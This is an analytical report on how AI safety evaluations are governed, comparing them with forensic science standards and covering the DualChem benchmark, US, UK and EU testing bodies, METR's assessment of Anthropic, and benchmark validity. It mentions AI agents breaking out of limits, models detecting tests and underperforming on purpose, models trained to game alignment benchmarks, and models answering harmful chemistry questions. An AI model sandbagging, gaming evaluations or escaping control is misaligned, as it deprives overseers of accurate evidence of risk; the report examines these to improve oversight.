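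Scale then tested about 30 leading models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered anyway. The models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to.

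With 600 questions, luck has a fairly small effect on the score. Treating them as a random sample of all the questions Scale could have asked gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the best models of roughly:

0.67 ± 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600) = 0.67 ± 0.04

The best models' true score would then lie between 63 and 71 per cent, well above the typical model's. But experts chose the questions deliberately, and a model that gets one question about a procedure wrong may get all the others about it wrong too, so the real uncertainty is larger. According to NIST's summary, NIST AI 800-3, a document on the statistics of such tests, argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results.

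The score does not show whether a novice could make a chemical weapon with the model's help. That depends on "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. A model that answers two-thirds of chemistry questions might provide almost no uplift if the answers are in textbooks. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group of novices the model and another only ordinary resources, such as a search engine. If 30 per cent of the first group completed a task and 20 per cent of the second, the uplift would be 10 percentage points.

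A score of 67 per cent does not by itself show whether a model is safe. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. A standard for this kind of test would have to set the score that should cause concern. It would also have to specify whether testers use the model with its safeguards on or off, how hard they try to get its best performance, and how they score a refusal. Counting refusals as wrong answers would understate the knowledge of a model that often refuses. Without agreement on these points, two competent teams could test the same model and report very different results.

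### The American centre

The centre that worked with Scale has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after an executive order that, according to CGTN (2026), required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute remained open, but it did not take part in an AI summit in Paris the following month.

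In May 2025, the administration was planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and leave its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which left out "safety". In May, he had told an audience that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but added, "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

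The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It took this third name after Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", of 29 September 2026. NASA changed its own wording because of the order, according to its updated version of Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). In this usage, "super intelligence" means AI in general.

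CAISSI has no founding statute. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give it one and authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million was too little for the centre's responsibilities and proposed $100 million a year. He withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew the right figure. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026, about three times what it gave OSAC.

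NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the tasks of the center, which is meant to be industry's main contact in the government for testing. These include helping industry develop voluntary standards and testing models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI must also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work with other NIST staff to secure US dominance of international standards.

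Those tasks could conflict, though less severely than those that led the 2009 committee to reject the Justice Department. CAISI tests American companies' models while promoting those companies' interests abroad, so it may be reluctant to publish a result that helps a foreign regulator. Its recent published assessments cover two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. That is weak evidence of bias, because both companies release their models openly, so anyone can test them without permission.

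CAISI needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements let it test models before and after release. Developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards or none (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*), so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by the time it signed the new agreements, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

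Its written guidance is newer and covers less. In October 2026 it and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents might break out of their limits during training or testing. These include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, and notifying the government. On 24 November it released a draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. Scale and CAISSI had published a benchmark related to uplift before NIST finished its guidance on evaluating uplift.

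In July 2026, another part of NIST launched a programme that grades AI models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### A secret standard and a voluntary accord

CAISSI leads only the government's unclassified evaluations. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing. According to the lobbying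 firm BGR (2026), it was weaker than a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before a planned signing, reportedly after the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

In August the White House went through the resulting framework with leading AI companies but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Secrecy has some justification, because publishing a detailed test of hacking skills could help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on it. But outside scientists cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether the agencies apply it consistently. A tester does not have to hide everything. Scale kept the DualChem questions private but publicly described the test and its results.

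On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised better internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight, commitments that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes that the accord also encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Nguyen expects them to form a self-regulatory body.

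Days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It plans to consult consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). By late 2026, NIST, the intelligence agencies and the companies all had some claim to write American standards for testing AI, and no law gave any of them priority.

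### Britain and the international network

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI with a larger budget. Ministers launched it in November 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, the institute used to be called an AI Safety Institute, a name it kept until February 2025. That year its website listed funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

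Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. It has no equivalent of the compliance notices that the Forensic Science Regulator can issue in England and Wales. Its most practical contribution to common standards may be Inspect, free software for running evaluations that it released in 2024. Teams that use the same software tend to run and record their tests in similar ways, even when no standards body requires it.

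Both institutes belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as founding members. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It has published a list of key practices and open questions on evaluation, which NIST describes on its website. The network cannot bind its members or the companies in their countries, but it lets government testers compare methods before each country chooses its own.

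### The formal standards committees

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, have run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies such as ANSI. Experts, many of them from industry, write the drafts. The committee's best-known publication is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation should manage its AI work. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they meet the standard.

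That certificate has the same limitation as a crime laboratory's accreditation to ISO 17025. The standard behind the certificate applies to organisations of every kind, from banks to hospitals, so it cannot specify how to test whether a model can explain how to make nerve gas.

The European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has a more direct connection to law. In 2023, the European Commission asked it for standards to support the EU's AI Act, which sets binding rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. Following these standards is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to do so. Once the Commission has formally listed a standard, a company that complies with it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act, while any other company has to show that it meets them some other way.

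The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the lack of finished standards was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to delay the rules. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date covers AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The British forensic regulator moved a deadline because police forces weren't ready, but in the EU the standards writers were among those who were late.

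### Europe's rules for the most powerful models

The postponement does not affect the part of the AI Act most relevant to a test like DualChem, which sets separate duties for developers of "general-purpose" models, the kind that power chatbots and coding agents. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and document attempts to make it misbehave.

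But few agreed protocols of this kind exist. In response, the European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter sets out how developers should identify severe risks, test for them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also covers the use of outside evaluators, with exceptions.

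Developers can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, or sign only part of it, as xAI did with the safety chapter, but they still have to obey the Act. Signatories have an accepted way to show that they comply, while other developers have to convince the Commission by different means. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

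The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing to a binding standard for AI safety evaluation. Its weakness is that it lets developers choose many of the tests and set their own limits on acceptable risk. The Commission therefore has to judge whether each developer's choices were good enough, which takes expertise and makes disputes likely.

### California and New York

American developers also face binding duties under state law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most strictly to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they take account of national and international standards. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside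 evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also requires each company to follow its own framework, so California can punish a developer for skipping a test it promised to run. But the law does not specify which tests a developer must promise. Critics made a similar complaint about the bloodstain quality standard. SB 53 could still make voluntary guidance enforceable. For example, if a developer's framework committed it to follow NIST's finished document on uplift, ignoring the document could break California law.

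New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's approach closely. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee it.

The federal government may override both laws. Trump issued an order in December 2025 aimed at limiting state AI laws (Lathrop GPM), but a president cannot repeal a state law, so he needs Congress or the courts. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt many state AI laws, establish CAISSI in statute and add federal provisions on the safety of the most powerful models. OpenAI published its own plan that week, which would copy state laws, including California's, New York's and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then stop the states from legislating (Institute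 for Security and Technology, 2026). Either plan could make the country's rules stronger or weaker, depending on how much of the state duties it keeps.

### The companies' forum and the Paris Call

The AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its stated aims include safety research, best practices for developing and releasing models, and sharing information with governments and academics, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Its members fund it, and it has published technical reports on how to design and conduct safety evaluations.

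In forensic science terms, the forum is a body of practitioners with no outside voting members. Its members have tested more unreleased models than anyone else, so its reports draw on experience that few outsiders have. But unlike a standards development organization (SDO), the forum does not have to balance interests or answer objections.

The most recent international agreement requires little more of its signatories. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to arrange outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta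 did not sign. A signatory that never arranged an outside test could argue that none had been appropriate, so a breach of the testing promise would be very hard to prove.

### Who could end them

The table compares the main bodies and laws.

| Body or law | Basis | Members or money | Must anyone comply? | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | NIST programme, no statute | Up to $10 million in 2026 | No | Commerce Secretary or President |
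| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision | About £66 million a year in 2025 | No | Ministers |
| International network | Agreement between governments | National institutes and the EU | No | Its members, by leaving |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Rules of private organisations | National standards bodies | Only if a law or contract requires it | ISO and IEC |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Private organisations, at the Commission's request | National standards bodies | No, but following a listed standard helps to prove compliance | CEN and CENELEC |
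| EU code of practice | AI Act | Written by independent experts | No, but the Act's own duties are binding | EU legislators, by changing the Act |
| Frontier Model Forum | Private association | Funded by member companies | No | Its members |
| California SB 53 | State statute | Attorney general enforces it | Yes, large developers | State legislature, Congress or courts |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute | Office in the financial regulator | Yes, from January 2027 | State legislature, Congress or courts |

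The two government institutes with the most hands-on testing experience have the weakest legal protection. A minister or cabinet secretary could close either without a vote, though Congress has specified a funding amount for CAISI, as it has for OSAC, and might object. The EU, California and New York laws are much harder to repeal, but they impose duties on developers and leave most of the technical content to others.

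A standards body that avoids closure can still have its mission changed. Unlike the forensic commission, the AI Safety Institute survived under President Trump, but his administration changed its name twice and gave it the job of resisting foreign regulation. Most of its testing work continued through those changes. A statute guaranteeing the institute's existence would not have prevented them, though it might have if it had also defined the institute's mission.

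## How far does AI evaluation resemble forensic science?

Courts accepted bite mark comparisons for decades before anyone measured how often examiners were wrong. AI developers and governments already use test scores to judge how dangerous a model is, although researchers have only recently started checking what many of those tests measure. Both fields also rely heavily on insiders. But they differ in ways that change what the forensic record can teach.

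### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A maths test made up of long word problems, for example, may partly measure reading.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, none later than 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept the papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

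Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity, even counting those whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users wanted. Just 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 48 per cent of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

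At least 27 per cent of the benchmarks included questions chosen partly because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions taken from a maths exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers. Critics of the bloodstain validation standard raised the same concern when they asked for test samples that reflect the conditions of the case.

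When two of the review's experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately well (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only 8 per cent of the benchmarks dealt with alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, so most of the findings concern tests of ability. The review also leaves out the private tests that developers and governments run.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, ranked 53 models. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in roughly the same order, but safety benchmarks that shared a label often agreed only weakly. One benchmark intended to measure social bias ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so a company could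 announce progress on bias when its model had simply become better at reasoning.

Two tests of "refusal" might agree only weakly because they measure different things that both matter, so weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues also used only public, automatically scored benchmarks that needed a single reply from the model, so their results do not cover private tests like DualChem or tests in which a model works through a long task. But the results do show that a standard requiring "a bias test", without saying which, would be almost meaningless.

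Validity is harder to establish for some AI tests than it was for firearms examination. The researchers who tested firearms examiners knew which gun had fired each bullet. Some AI tests have equally clear answers, since a model told to break into a test computer either gets in or doesn't. But nobody knows the correct answer when the test is whether a model would try to escape human control if it had the chance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring this, and that companies may simply have trained their models to do well on the alignment benchmarks they report. Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, but was giving personal views. The forensic lesson about validating a method before relying on it therefore applies at least as strongly to AI.

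### Who sits on the committees?

The best published figures on who writes AI standards concern JTC 21, the European committee drafting standards to support the AI Act. They come from *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which identified 143 participants. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent, according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025). In a question to the European Commission, the group put academics at 16 per cent and civil society at 9 per cent. The Commission replied that inclusiveness was a priority and that several of its officials were following the work (European Commission, 2025).

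Insiders thus have a smaller majority on JTC 21 than forensic practitioners had on OSAC, and only if consultants count as insiders, since company representatives alone made up 38 per cent. Some consultants may work mainly for AI developers, while others may advise hospitals or public agencies. As in the document examiners' dispute, the result depends on how one groups the members. "Company" is also a broad category, because the AI Act covers many businesses that buy AI systems or build them into other products.

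Participation figures cannot establish capture by themselves, because they don't measure whose views prevailed. JTC 21's formal members are national standards bodies, and anyone in a participating country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, as a trade union newsletter explains (ETUC 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into how the Commission keeps the process transparent and inclusive.

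The shortage of outsiders also has a different cause in AI. Kafadar thought forensic committees might have to shrink because so few outside scientists knew the field's problems. In AI, many university researchers study the models, and the two benchmark reviews came largely from universities, but these researchers usually lack access to unreleased models and companies' internal records. Reserving seats for academics would therefore achieve less than it would have in forensic science, unless the seats came with a right to see that evidence.

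### What METR saw at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the results of an unusually deep look inside the AI developer Anthropic, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because when a company's models help to build their successors, the new models may develop dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test for them.

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. It also saw training metrics, computing budgets, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage from its report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR did not ask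 to try the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

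Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. According to METR, the company redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

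Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious one, because if rapid progress is itself dangerous, publishing a guide to faster progress would add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose mattered more. The fibre subcommittee's appeal to cost raised a similar doubt about its motives.

Redactions do not always matter this much. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Research speed may be an especially difficult subject because so much of the evidence is a trade secret.

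### The August risk report

METR's access also allowed it to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

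METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The published sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But few people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would guess that the company's own estimate was so close to 2, and nobody outside Anthropic could have known this without seeing the private version. Firearms testimony that a gun "could not be excluded" has the same fault. In both cases, people need the underlying result as well as a carefully worded summary.

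### Can an evaluator criticise its host?

Most crime laboratories belonged to police agencies, which controlled their budgets. METR depends on Anthropic in a different way. It took no payment for the assessment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announces closer cooperation, says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

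But Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

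Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, citing its small staff and its own admission that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges doubts that METR could meet that standard. Most importantly, Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

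METR's record is better than this suggests. A May review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's case rested partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing. Despite this criticism, Anthropic gave METR deeper access three months later. But that was Anthropic's choice, and another developer might choose differently. Rules about money and shares would not solve this problem, because the evaluator mainly needs access from the developer.

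### Differences that change the lessons

Unlike a crime laboratory, which tests evidence against someone else, an AI developer tests its own product and gains directly if a test misses a danger, so the forensic lesson about independence applies even more strongly. But the lesson about inconclusive results is reversed. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt, so an examiner who admits to being unsure usually protects the defendant. If a developer can release a model unless someone proves it dangerous, an unclear result protects the developer. A standard for AI evaluation would therefore need to settle who bears the burden of proof, which forensic standards could leave to criminal law.

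A handful of companies make the most capable AI models, whereas hundreds of laboratories and smaller units do American forensic work. This weakens the case for giving practitioners a majority on an AI standards body. NIST gave forensic practitioners a majority to win over the laboratories, but a government can negotiate with six AI companies one at a time. It can also identify those companies easily, whereas the British forensic regulator started without a list of providers.

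But having only a few large companies may also make enforcement harder. The House of Lords worried that the forensic regulator would hesitate to punish Eurofins because the police could not manage without it, and governments may come to depend on a leading AI developer in the same way. The field also includes more than a handful of companies. Desai and colleagues tested models from 31 families, including some that anyone can download and modify, so a standard designed around six large companies might suit the rest of the field badly.

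Forensic validation studies can stay useful for much longer than AI tests. The FBI's 2011 study of fingerprint examiners is still informative because fingerprints have not changed and the method has changed slowly. An AI test can become useless within months. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August 2026, according to a blog post about the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models did so well on them that the scores could no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

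METR tracks how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, a model can complete about half the time. An analysis from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, although its author expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. At tenfold a year, it doubles every:

12 ÷ log₂(10) ≈ 3.6 months

A test built around one-hour tasks would then need ten-hour tasks a year later. OSAC's fibre guide took more than four years to finish. JTC 21 has tried to speed up by setting strict time limits for handling comments. Even so, a committee that wrote exact test questions into a standard would probably publish them too late to be useful.

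No court routinely examines the results of AI safety tests, so the lessons about rules of evidence, such as the danger that a judge will accept a vacuous standard as proof of reliability, apply less strongly to AI. The lack of court review also strengthens the case for letting outsiders see the evidence. Outsiders exposed the Mayfield error and the mistakes in Washington's DNA work by examining the same evidence. Criminal cases lead to such re-examination fairly often because two sides are arguing over the same evidence, but AI evaluation has no opposing side with a right to the data.

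Cotra proposes instead that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of this. Mowshowitz supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would at least get the full report to people outside it.

Models also increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them, which strengthens the lesson from forensic science that test cases should look like ordinary work.

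### Would another field be a better guide?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike METR, these supervisors have the legal power to demand documents and can stay even if the bank asks them to leave.

Drug approval is probably the best alternative to forensic science as a comparison for AI evaluation. A drug company runs the trials of its own product, as an AI developer does. In the United States, it must then give the results to the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse to let it sell the drug. The agency's reviewers can see trade secrets without publishing them, so a company cannot use confidentiality to keep evidence from the regulator. The company also bears the burden of proving that the drug is safe and effective. The methods are similar too, since an uplift study is a kind of randomised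 trial. Forensic science has never had a regulator that approved each method before laboratories could use it.

Aviation, like AI, has a few large manufacturers whose products can kill people who had no say in the risk. American regulators let manufacturers' employees carry out some safety checks on the government's behalf, and they relied heavily on Boeing when they approved the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. This arrangement is closer to AI developers testing their own models than anything in a crime laboratory is. Financial audit is another plausible guide, because a company pays an outside auditor to examine its confidential records. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors.

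These fields are better guides than forensic science to the powers an outside evaluator needs, but they have advantages that AI evaluation lacks. Accountants have detailed rules that define a correct set of accounts, and aircraft engineers can draw on decades of crash investigations. A drug stays the same after approval, and its maker does not normally use it to invent the next one. METR's assessment was largely about models that Anthropic was using internally before any release, when a regulator that only controlled sales would have had no authority over them.

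Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because the companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. Even an auditor with full legal powers would have to decide what to check the company against. Forensic science is the better guide to that problem because its committees also had to write standards before researchers had settled which methods worked, and they relied on insiders to do it.

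## How should a standards body for AI evaluation be built?

Critics of the bloodstain validation standard complained that a laboratory could follow it and still learn almost nothing about its error rate. An AI standard could have the same fault. Suppose a committee wants developers to test whether their models can break into computer networks, and adopts this clause:

> The developer shall have a written testing procedure.

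A developer could meet the standard by writing a single page that told staff to try the model once and write down what happened. An auditor would check that the page existed, and the developer could then truthfully claim to comply.

### A clause that a developer could fail

A usable version might read like this:

1. Before release, an outside evaluator shall test whether the model can take control of a simulated company network without human help. The evaluator shall switch off the model's safeguards and give it the tools and computing time that a well-funded attacker could buy.
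2. The evaluator shall draw at least 300 networks at random from a larger private pool, and let the model make ten attempts on each.
3. The model passes if it takes control of none of them. The evaluator shall register this criterion, and a definition of "control", before the first attempt.
4. The developer shall not see the networks beforehand. The people who score the attempts shall not know which model made them.
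5. The evaluator shall mix in 30 easier networks that older models have already broken into. If the model fails on most of these, the test is void.
6. The evaluator shall publish the number of attempts, successes and abandoned runs, and disclose any earlier test of the same model. Details that could help an attacker shall go only to the standards body.

The numbers are illustrative, and a real committee would have to justify its own. The fifth rule guards against a faulty set-up. It also partly protects against a model that detects the test and underperforms, although such a model could still do well on the easy networks and underperform only on the hard ones.

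This clause would be expensive because someone would have to build several hundred different networks and replace them when they leak. The body would also need other clauses for chemistry, biology and so on. But every standard should at least specify the test conditions, the number of trials, the pass mark, the blinding and what the evaluator must disclose. Experienced testers may object that they find the worst problems by following up odd behaviour, which no clause can specify in advance. The standard should therefore be a minimum, and evaluators should be free to run further tests and report them separately.

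### What a clean result proves

If a model takes control of none of the 300 networks, the evaluator can use a shortcut called the rule of three to claim that the model could take over fewer than about 1 per cent of networks like those in the pool.

Call each takeover a failure, and let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

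(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. A hundred trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, and 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1 per cent. Even 0.1 per cent may be too high if attackers can keep trying, because at that rate 1,000 independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

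The calculation works only if the trials are independent. The clause requires 3,000 attempts, but the pass mark counts networks rather than attempts because ten attempts on one network are closely correlated. A model that misses the way in once will probably miss it again.

Related test prompts cause the same problem. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 dangerous requests, rewords each in 100 ways, and finds that the model refuses all 3,000. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a request, the evaluator has run only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent. In most tests, responses to the rewordings will be partly correlated. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 prompts are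 equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

An evaluator who sees no failures also can't tell from that test whether failures come in clusters. They must estimate the correlation from other models or, more cautiously, count only the 30 requests. And attackers search for a prompt that works instead of choosing prompts at random, so a low average failure rate may not protect against them.

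A zero-failure rule can also fail models that are within the permitted rate. A model that could take over 0.5 per cent of networks, half the permitted rate, would still fail the 300-network test about 78 per cent of the time. The committee could let evaluators choose a larger test in advance, since one takeover in about 475 networks supports the same 1 per cent limit.

### Who votes

Insiders should not have a majority. The main argument for an insider majority in forensic science is that it helps win over hundreds of laboratories, which hardly applies to AI, where there are only a few large developers. A reasonable limit is a third of the votes for everyone whose income depends on developers, including consultants. The body should classify members by who pays them, because the document examiners' committee met its balance rule even though one profession held 19 of the 25 seats. Companies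 that sell evaluations need a separate limit because every new testing requirement brings them business.

California nearly created a standards body in which industry would have had few votes. SB 813, a bill on AI auditing, would have set up a seven-member commission with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The other seats were for an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, the head of the state accountancy board and the attorney general. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge tests in fields as different as health care and cybersecurity. Legislators removed the commission from the bill in August 2026, shortly before it passed.

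The Chamber had a point, because developers' employees know things about unreleased models that outsiders do not, and a body that excludes them will make avoidable mistakes. The committee's analysis suggested having working groups develop standards and make recommendations to the full commission, which would let the body use insiders' knowledge without giving them the final vote. Outsiders need seats in the working groups as well, because in OSAC's early years its statisticians often saw documents too late to rewrite them. Outsiders would also need pay and access to unpublished results, neither of which is easy to provide.

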